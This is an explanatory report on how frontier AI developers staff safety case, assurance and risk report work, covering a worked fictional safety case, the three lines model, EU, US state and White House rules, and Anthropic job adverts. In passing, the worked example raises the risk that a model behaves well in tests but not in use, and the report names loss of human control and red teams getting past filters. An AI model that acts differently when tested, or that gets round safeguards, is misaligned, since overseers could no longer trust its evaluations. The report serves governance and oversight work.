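# Internal assurance and safety case teams at frontier AI developers, 2024 to 2026

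## What do assurance and safety case teams at an AI developer do?

Frontier AI developers train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their models can write software and explain laboratory methods, which might also help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Before a developer trains or releases a model, someone at the company has to judge whether it is safe enough. Between 2024 and 2026, developers hired people to inform that judgement by writing out the argument that a model is safe, looking for flaws in it, and coordinating the tests it relies on. The usual terms for this work, "assurance" and "safety case", come from older industries.

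Assurance is work that gives decision makers justified confidence in a safety claim. It differs from the work that makes the system safer, much as surveying a bridge differs from strengthening it. Corporate auditors use the word a little more narrowly, to mean evidence-backed statements that a company's governance, risk management and controls are effective (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*).

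A safety case is a reasoned argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts. The objective is the claim to defend, ideally with a number, such as a chance of less than one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones that together imply it. The evidence, which can include test results, expert opinion and records of procedure, supports the most specific claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and which filters are running, and a large enough change in those conditions requires a new or amended case. Good test results alone are not a safety case, because the developer must also explain why they show that the system is safe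 enough. The developer has the burden of proof, since readers start from the assumption that the system is unsafe.

Safety cases arose in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to doubt that following design rules made operators think through the safety of a whole plant. Their use has since spread, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do. Some engineers have long warned that safety cases can give false comfort because good ones are hard to write and review. For AI, the easiest argument so far has been inability, which means that the model could not cause serious harm even if someone tried to use it that way. Once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, the developer must argue instead that safeguards contain it or that the model will reliably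 not use it. The methods for supporting these arguments are much less mature.

Developers already publish documents that cover part of this work. A frontier safety framework is a company-wide policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Amazon's threshold, given in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), covers models that give expert-level instruction, beyond what public tools offer, that would let a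 non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model, reports the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes what it calls a risk report every three to six months. The report assesses the overall risk of the company's models, including how effective its safeguards and security are and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

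Full safety cases are harder to find. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues noted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that customers who build on frontier models would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that developers do not currently provide one.

### Six jobs under one word

People often use "safety" to describe several jobs with different aims. The first is to make the model safer. Researchers train it to refuse dangerous requests, engineers build classifiers (filters that block harmful requests and answers), and security staff guard the files that hold the trained model.

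Testing is a separate job. Amazon, for example, gave Nova 2.0 Lite multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry. It combined such automated tests with "uplift" studies, which measure how much more people can do with the model's help than without it. Other testers, called a red team, try to get around the safeguards as an attacker would. A test gives a narrow result, such as how many requests got through after a certain number of hours of trying.

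Safety case writers then explain what the answers show overall. They decide which claims the release depends on, match each claim with evidence, and list the assumptions that would invalidate the argument if false. Much of the work is chasing other teams for results that fit the claims, because tests designed for other purposes rarely do.

In stress-testing, people who did not write a safety argument look for flaws in the argument and its evidence. This differs from red-teaming, which looks for flaws in the model. A stress-tester may well find that the red team tested the wrong version of the product, even if its work was excellent. After stress-testing, whoever has the formal power to do so decides whether to train, release, delay or cancel.

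The sixth job is compliance work, which means showing that the company has met the terms of a law, contract or policy, whether or not the system is safe. Assurance work checks whether claims about the system are true. A company can publish every required document on time and still be wrong about its model. Anthropic's policy provides for a roughly annual outside review that "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Buhl and colleagues argue that a developer that shows it followed its own framework has not yet made a safety case, because it must also explain why following the framework keeps risk acceptable. Compliance and assurance overlap when the rule itself requires a sound argument, and whether the company has complied then depends a good deal on who judges the argument.

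### An invented case, from claim to signature

Larkfield, the company in this example, is fictional, and so are its numbers. The structure of the argument comes from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which provides a template for developers in this position.

Larkfield wants to release a new assistant. Its tests show that without safeguards, the model would give a novice real help towards making a biological weapon, so the safety case team cannot argue that the model is incapable of helping. The team instead drafts this claim: "With its safeguards in place, the model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon." It sets the limit for "materially" at 0.01 additional successful attacks per year, or one a century. It then divides the claim into parts that somebody can check.

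| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Helping novices along the pathway under test is the only way the model could push this risk over the limit | Biosecurity experts' reading of the capability tests |
| The test requests resemble what a real novice would ask | A second group of experts reviewed the list |
| The red team is at least as able and determined as a real novice | Larkfield hired people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them for each success and gives them no shares |
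| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use | Engineers compared the two configurations |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Experts judge that it could not fake good behaviour reliably |
| If the safeguards weaken, Larkfield will repair them or restrict access within a month | A written procedure, and a simulation in which risk takes three months to cross the limit |

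These pieces meet in a calculation. In the model that Clymer and colleagues propose, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to put into an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after that much time. The integral is simply the average chance of success over everyone who tries. The model's contribution, its uplift, is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant at all. Safeguards come in through time. A novice who could reach some chance of success after ten weeks with the bare model now needs ten weeks plus however long it takes to get past the filters, and many people will give up first.

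Larkfield counts successful attacks and leaves out the damage each one does, because that is the same with or without the assistant. It assumes ten attempts a year. The average chance of success is 0.1 per cent with no assistant, 1 per cent with the model without safeguards and 0.15 per cent with the safeguarded model. The safeguarded model therefore adds 0.05 percentage points per attempt, or 0.005 successful attacks a year, which is half the limit.

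A reviewer who did not work on the draft now asks for a list of every route to the model. The list includes a tool that outside contractors use to rate the model's answers, and the filters do not run there. The red team had tested only the public app and the programming interface. If one attempt in ten came through the contractor tool, there would be nine attempts at an extra 0.05 per cent and one at an extra 0.9 per cent, or 0.0135 attacks per year, which is over the limit. The test results in the draft were all correct, but the fourth sub-claim was false because the comparison of safeguards had left out a route.

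The team rewrites the claim: "Through the public app and the programming interface, with filters running, the model adds fewer than 0.01 successful novice attacks per year. Contractors have no access until the filters run on their tool and the red team has tested it." This claim is narrower, and it requires another department to act before release. The lead writer signs for the accuracy of the argument. The reviewer signs a separate note that records the objection, how the team met it and what doubts remain. The chief executive and a designated safety officer sign the decision. Anthropic's procedure for risk reports is similar. Subject experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) then approve it, and the board receives the decision and the internal criticism.

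A problem much like the contractor one has occurred in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report to describe a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse, according to the investor feed Webull, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

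Larkfield's revised claim would still be open to dispute. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, most of which come from expert judgement. A developer also cannot assume that its filters are strong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that safeguards did little to impede novices, though the tasks were done on computers and not in a laboratory.

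### Where the jobs sit in a company

Banks and other large companies have long had a version of this problem, in which many teams deal with the same risk and nobody is sure who is responsible for it. A common remedy is the three lines model. Its current version, published by the professional body for internal auditors (The IIA, 2020), revises an older scheme. The first line builds and sells the product and manages the risks that come with it. The second line supplies expertise, monitors the first line and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, a team outside management that checks the other two and reports directly to the board.

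Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) was the first concrete proposal for how an AI company could adopt the three-lines scheme. Schuett put researchers and product managers in the first line, risk, legal and compliance staff in the second, and internal audit in the third. He did not discuss safety case teams, but his rules are enough to assign each of the six jobs to a line.

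| Job | Line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Making the model safer | First | Those who create a risk manage it |
| Testing | First or second | Second if a separate team runs tests that the model's builders have not seen |
| Writing the argument | First, with help from the second | The builders must account for the risk; specialists supply methods and templates |
| Stress-testing | Second or third | Third only if the critics are independent of management and report to the board |
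| Deciding | Executives at the head of the first line | The board oversees them from outside the lines |
| Compliance work | Usually second | First if the team must itself secure compliance and does not merely advise |

Independence matters most in stress-testing. Even an honest and skilled critic who reports to the executive in charge of the release has a boss who wants the product out. Buhl and colleagues therefore recommend that different parts of the company write, review and stress-test a safety case. They also acknowledge that the most independent reviewers tend to have the least time and the least hands-on knowledge of the models. Schuett distinguishes two purposes of an audit, which match the split between compliance and assurance. A "compliance audit" checks conduct against laws, standards or principles, and a "risk audit" looks for dangers that nobody has listed.

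It is unclear how well the three lines model works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75 per cent said their organisation followed it, but Schuett could find no high-quality study showing that it reduces risk. Critics from banking say that second-line staff are too close to the staff who generate revenue and often lack the skill to challenge them. Dividing responsibility among several people may also leave no one accountable.

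Schuett (2023) argued for the third line at greater length in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, which he revised in 2024. From public information, no frontier developer appeared to have such a function for its AI risks. He thought auditors could catch faults that everyone else had reason to overlook. A developer may never test for some dangerous ability. The people who test a model are often the people who built it, and they may play down a worrying result. Staff facing a costly pause may follow the safety framework only on paper. An auditor who sits in on meetings, interviews staff and reads the files has some chance of noticing these problems. Auditors would also help the board, whose outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. The head of audit would tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of the risk. Finally,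 an engineer whose research lead threatened to fire them for speaking up could take the matter to internal audit.

Schuett acknowledged that internal audit has limits. It slows releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett guessed that auditors might have added further weeks or months, a delay he would have welcomed. Executives also find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. The benefits depend on who does the job, and few people know both AI and auditing. For these reasons he wanted outside auditors as well, and eventually regulation.

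In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues distinguished audits of the model, of the technical systems around it, and of the company's governance. Findings about the model become outdated fastest because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards, while governance changes slowly. Larkfield's unfiltered contractor tool is a fault in the surrounding systems, and testing the public app could not have revealed it. Gomez and colleagues found plenty of outside testing of particular capabilities and safeguards at frontier developers, but little evidence of assurance that covered governance across the company or adherence to its safety framework.

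To tell whether this has changed, one has to look beyond job titles and organisation charts and find out who does these jobs at each developer, how many people do them, and what power they have when they say no.

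## What did laws and public commitments lead developers to expect?

The first safety duties that frontier developers shared were voluntary. On 21 May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. The companies could change their approach later if they explained the change in public.

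The commitments contain one clause on staff, in which each company promised to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work. The clause doesn't specify any post or define "sufficient", so a company could meet it by hiring a department or by adding the work to an existing employee's job description. The promise of a framework was easier to check. By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which had signed the commitments in Seoul.

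A California bill from February 2024 would have required safety and security protocols, detailed risk assessments, annual audits, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Both houses passed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August. The governor vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. San Francisco developers therefore had reason to prepare for annual audits during much of 2024, but much less reason after the veto.

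In the King's Speech of July 2024, the UK government also promised legislation to place binding requirements on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI systems. It repeated the pledge in a response on the cyber security of AI. British officials were also unusual in taking an interest in safety cases themselves. Geoffrey Irving of the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the government body that tests frontier models, wrote in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) that the institute would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed then. Britain has not passed a frontier AI law, and Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted international principles to come before a dedicated bill.

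### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act leaves the detail to a code of practice, which circulated in draft from November 2024 and which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) turns the four duties into ten commitments. The commitments cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current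 industry practice.

Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. Those that do not sign must show their compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even for signatories, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Under the timetable in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for new models in August 2026 and will gain it for older models a year later. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

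The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, as Reuters (2025) had reported it would, so it must prove in some other way that it complies on transparency and copyright. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are not on the list either.

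The Code requires signatories to write something close to a safety case, though it never uses the term. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must contain a detailed justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, an account of how the company decided to go ahead, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Larkfield's rule that contractors get no access until the filters run on their tool would be one such condition. The justification must also include a safety margin, to allow for tests that understate what the model can do and for safeguards that attackers get round. As evidence, the company must supply all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test.

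The Model Report has the objective, evidence and scope that Buhl and colleagues describe as parts of a safety case, but the fourth part, the argument, is looser. The Code does not require a signatory to break its main claim into smaller ones that somebody can check, or require anyone other than the writers to challenge the reasoning.

The AI Office must have access to the report by the day the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days, but only if it provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification, so the company can delay other parts of the paperwork but still has to finish the justification before launch.

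After launch, a signatory must update the report when it has reason to think that an incident, a new tool for the model, a better testing method or another development has seriously undermined the justification. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed. Readers outside the AI Office may see little of this, because a signatory has to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

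Commitment 8 deals with who does what. It defines four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that counts as sufficient.

| Responsibility | What it covers | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
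| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the company's processes are adequate | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with an internal audit function "or equivalent" and outside assurance as appropriate |

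This is the three lines model under other names. Ownership is the first line, support and monitoring the second, and assurance the third, with the board above them. The Code thus included the third-line role that Schuett had found no public sign of at frontier developers.

The arrangement in the table is one way to satisfy the commitment, and a company can argue that a different one suits its structure. The same measure also refers to internal assurance providers only "if available". The assurance role covers only whether the company's processes are adequate. A head of audit at Larkfield could truthfully tell the board that the company had a sound procedure for reviewing safety arguments without ever learning that the contractor tool had no filters. The yearly assessment of the framework is broader. A signatory must assess whether its processes suit the risks its models pose, which is an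 assurance question, and whether it has followed those processes, which is a compliance question.

The Code requires a signatory's board to oversee the allocation of people, money, information and computing power in proportion to the risk, but it sets no headcount, which leaves the company considerable discretion. The requirements for model testers are much more specific. Suitable backgrounds include a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, having designed a published and widely used test, or three years of work in the field. Testers need access to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an adequate period for most tests. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or the company searched early and found no one suitable.

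The Code lists the experience a tester should have in nearly enough detail for a job advertisement. There is no comparable list for the people who write the safety case or audit the process.

### The American states

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the SB 1047 veto, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The Act relies mainly on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices, but the Act does not require the company to fill a specific post or undergo an audit. The Act also protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the Act.

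California's legislature gave developers reason to expect more legislation. It wrote in its findings (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

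The reporting deadlines also create a staffing problem. A company that sells the same model in Europe, California and New York will have at least three sets of deadlines to meet. In Europe alone, a signatory of the Code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The company needs someone on call who can quickly decide whether an event must be reported and to which authority. This is mostly compliance work, though it depends on engineers who can work out what the model did.

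Illinois added the audit that California had dropped. SB 315 became law in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027, and otherwise resembles California's Act. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, which gave developers about a year and a half from the signing to assemble their records.

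### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary measures to requirements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and certain critical infrastructure operators access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

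On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both the Seoul commitments and the European Code, did not sign the accord.

The two-page Accord describes four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). First, a company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes what the team finds. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator should assess the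 same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

This is more specific about staff than SB 53. A company needs a group whose job is to check the controls, and lawyers who track filing dates would not qualify. It requires less reasoning than the European Code, because the company does not have to write down why a model is safe enough to release. An internal team could therefore confirm that every filter was running as designed even if the company had no good argument that the filters were sufficient.

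The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

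Four weeks is very little time to recruit a new team, and the December wording makes it easier to avoid recruiting one. The companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", in the White House's words as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In September, the internal team's task was to check the controls. Monitoring model safety is closer to what these companies' safety researchers and testers already do, so a company might satisfy the new wording by renaming an existing group.

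The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration had announced no means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as inviting the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Still, the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the agreement a start. A cautious general counsel could reasonably treat it as a preview of later legislation.

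Lawsuits may pressure the companies sooner. Duball also described a class action against OpenAI over a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by claiming that its system acted autonomously. In such a case, a written safety argument could help either side, depending on what the company knew and what it left out.

### What each instrument requires

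None of the seven instruments appears to require a safety case by name, and only the European Code requires anything much like one.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Safety case | Published framework | Report | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | No | No | Yes | No set report, but a promise of public transparency | No |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Never became law | No, but detailed risk assessments | Yes, a redacted safety protocol | Incidents, within 72 hours | Yes, annual |
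| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Signing is voluntary; the AI Act binds | Not by name, but a detailed justification of acceptable risk | A framework for the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | A Model Report before release, and incidents | Outside model tests, with exceptions; internal audit as part of the model arrangement |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | Yes | No | Yes | With each new frontier model, and incidents within 15 days | No |
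| New York RAISE Act (in effect January 2027) | Yes | No | Yes | Incidents, within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (in effect January 2027) | Yes | None reported | Yes, as in California | Similar to California's | Yes, annual from 2028 |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | No | No | No | Internal, to a board committee | Yes, by an outside auditor or evaluator |

A developer that read these documents as they appeared would have expected to need a published framework from May 2024 onwards. It would also have expected an audit when SB 1047 was proposed, less so after the veto, and again in 2026. Only the EU imposed a duty to justify a release in writing, and Meta, which did not sign the Code, had no agreed format for meeting it.

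"Audit" is the least clearly defined term in the table. The Accord requires companies to bring in independent assessors, but Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might help to design a company's controls and then assess them. It might also accept a brief so narrow that a favourable report omits the main risks, and customers could mistake that report for a general endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and stands to gain if the rules favour accredited firms, but the Accord does leave these points undefined.

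The European drafters partly closed this gap by defining an independent external party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions. Outside evaluators must also have expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. The definition still leaves some doubt about whether a firm that earns most of its income from one developer's fees counts as independent.

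Competence is a separate difficulty because, as Desai observed, neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are qualified by their background to assess everything. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers work, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and internal controls. As the Accord stands, a company could meet the December deadline by hiring people with only one of these backgrounds, such as accountants who have never tested a model.

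## How did Anthropic staff its safety case and risk report work?

Anthropic was advertising for people to write safety cases in the summer of 2024, when no law in force required one. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was less than a year old, and the company had just set up a Responsible Scaling Team to carry it out. Job adverts are the main public record of whom that team wanted, and several survive only as copies on recruitment sites. They show what work the company had in mind and what it would pay, but not whether anyone took the post, how long they stayed or what they did. The documents Anthropic has published since then are better evidence that somebody did the work, but not of who did it.

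### The Responsible Scaling Team of 2024

A 2024 Anthropic job advert, *Generalist, Responsible Scaling Team*, divided the team's work into three streams. The capability evaluations stream would design and run tests for dangerous abilities. The safety mitigations stream would turn research into safeguards and deploy them. The risk management and governance stream would provide "independent oversight and assurance" that the company kept its RSP commitments. Anthropic planned to borrow methods from nuclear security, aerospace, self-driving cars and several other fields, though it thought none was a perfect match.

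Anthropic was collecting names while it looked for two leads, not hiring a generalist as the title implied. Both leads would be called Safety Case Specialist, one for capability evaluations and one for safety mitigations. The titles suggest that the company at the time saw a safety case as the product of both streams, with one specialist arguing about what a model could do and the other about whether the safeguards would work. It is less clear what "independent" meant in the third stream, because the overseers would sit in the same team as the people who ran the tests and rolled out the safeguards. Under the three lines model, that makes them second line at best.

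Anthropic advertised for a *Safety Case Specialist (Safety Mitigations)* on 26 July 2024, offering $320,000 to $405,000. The specialist would write safety cases showing that Anthropic's safeguards reduced the risk from models with dangerous abilities, create templates for later cases, and present the findings to the board. The job resembles the lead writer's at Larkfield, except that the specialist would also look for gaps in the safeguards. The same person would therefore argue that the safeguards worked and look for reasons they might not. Buhl and colleagues would also have someone else check the case, though the writer still needs to look for gaps to write a good one.

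The title of Anthropic's London post, *Safety Cases Manager, Responsible Scaling Team, London*, was misleading, because its list of duties doesn't mention safety cases. The post offered £265,000 to £400,000. The manager would lead work on safeguards from first requirements to final checks, including access controls, monitoring and incident response. Sample projects included creating a standard process for reviewing new models before release and working with the companies that distribute Anthropic's models to make sure they met its security requirements. Most of this work is making the model safer, so a count of safety case writers based on job titles would wrongly include this post.

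By May 2024 Anthropic had advertised separately for a Risk Manager to work on the third stream. The Risk Manager would run "fire drills" to test the policy's procedures. A drill might start with a made-up test result that crosses a threshold, to see whether the right people hear about it and act. The Risk Manager would also maintain confidential channels for staff to report breakdowns and near misses, and help the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) brief the board before release decisions. Applicants needed to know methods such as STPA, which engineers use to find how a system of people and machines can become dangerous even when no single part fails.

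Of the 2024 posts, Risk Manager was the closest to assurance, but its scope was narrower than judging whether a model was safe. The Risk Manager would track the main risks to meeting RSP commitments, so much of the job was compliance work. The rest would involve working with the Alignment Stress-Testing team, which reviews Anthropic's safety arguments.

Anthropic needed someone to track its commitments. Anthropic (2026) lists the first year's shortfalls in an October 2024 entry in its log of changes to the policy. The company had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one field were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better process for tracking compliance.

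### From specialists to coordinators

Eighteen months later Anthropic was recruiting for different work. On its job board, it advertised for a *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, with a salary of $190,000 to $285,000. It wanted a "pragmatic generalist", the kind of applicant it had put on a waiting list in 2024. The programme manager would gather information from across the company, help to analyse risks, and advise the policy team on regulation that touched the RSP. The duties do not include writing safety cases or presenting to the board. A copy of the advert on the recruitment site MisuJob is dated 16 January 2026 and marked as closed, so Anthropic may have hired someone or stopped looking.

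Version 3.0 of the RSP came out on 24 February, more than five weeks after the January advert. It introduced the risk report and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals for improving safeguards. The advert had already described the team's work as "forward-looking plans" for better safeguards and "ongoing assessments" of catastrophic risk. Anthropic seems to have been recruiting for the new system before announcing it.

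The clearest description of report production comes from a second 2026 advert, Anthropic's *Research Operations, External Artifacts*, which survives as a copy from August. For $260,000 to $310,000, the holder would run each risk report from first draft to publication. The post sits in Research Operations and not in the RSP team. Dozens of researchers contribute to a report, and they come from several parts of the company:

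- the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities
- Safeguards, which builds filters and deals with misuse
- Alignment, which studies whether models behave as intended
- Interpretability, which studies what happens inside them
- capabilities research, which makes the models more able

Much of the job is chasing late drafts, settling disagreements and keeping a list of open questions. But whoever holds it would also look for risk claims that contradict each other and gaps between internal findings and the draft, and would push back "when a safety argument doesn't hold together". Those are assurance tasks, and this person is well placed to do them as the only one who reads every section closely. They might notice, for instance, that one section relies on monitoring that another describes as unfinished.

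The operations specialist, however, is also responsible for getting the report out on time, so raising a serious objection in the last week would threaten their own deadline. They would not manage the researchers, and Anthropic preferred applicants who could "coordinate and influence without direct authority". The Risk Manager and the London manager also had to persuade people they did not manage. The 2024 specialist would have taken findings to the board in person, but the 2026 advert includes no similar route for the operations specialist.

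The 2026 advert lists experience with safety cases only as a preferred background, alongside security disclosures and clinical reporting. Such experience was also only an advantage in 2024, although the job then, unlike the 2026 one, was to write safety cases.

| Post | Year | Salary | Main duties | Closest of the six jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Manager | 2024 | Not shown | Test the policy's procedures, run reporting channels, help to brief the board | Compliance work, with some stress-testing |
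| Safety Case Specialist | 2024 | $320,000 to $405,000 | Write safety cases and templates, present to the board | Writing the argument |
| Safety Cases Manager, London | 2024 | £265,000 to £400,000 | Lead the building of safeguards | Making the model safer |
| RSP programme manager | 2026 | $190,000 to $285,000 | Gather information on risk, help to set goals for safeguards | Compliance work and help with the argument |
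| Research operations, risk reports | 2026 | $260,000 to $310,000 | Coordinate, edit and sometimes write risk reports | Writing the argument |

The lowest salary for the 2024 specialist is higher than the top salary for either 2026 post. This does not necessarily mean Anthropic had come to value the work less, because the specialists were to lead workstreams and the figures leave out company shares. More importantly, researchers with other job titles now write the sections of a risk report. Anthropic may have stopped looking for a few specialist authors and spread the writing among its researchers, with a coordinator to bring it together. The adverts would look much the same if it had filled the specialist posts in 2024 and never needed to advertise them again.

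### What changed when safety cases became risk reports

For a time, Anthropic's policy moved towards safety cases. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the October 2024 version drew on safety case methods. Until then, a model had to stay below preset limits on preset tests. Afterwards, staff had to make an affirmative case in a Capability Report that the model was far enough from each capability threshold, and a Safeguards Report covered the protections.

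These documents supported a firm commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Work could go ahead only if the safety case concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause, recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and introduced risk reports and roadmaps to compensate, without lowering any safeguard already in place. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It still promises to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model.

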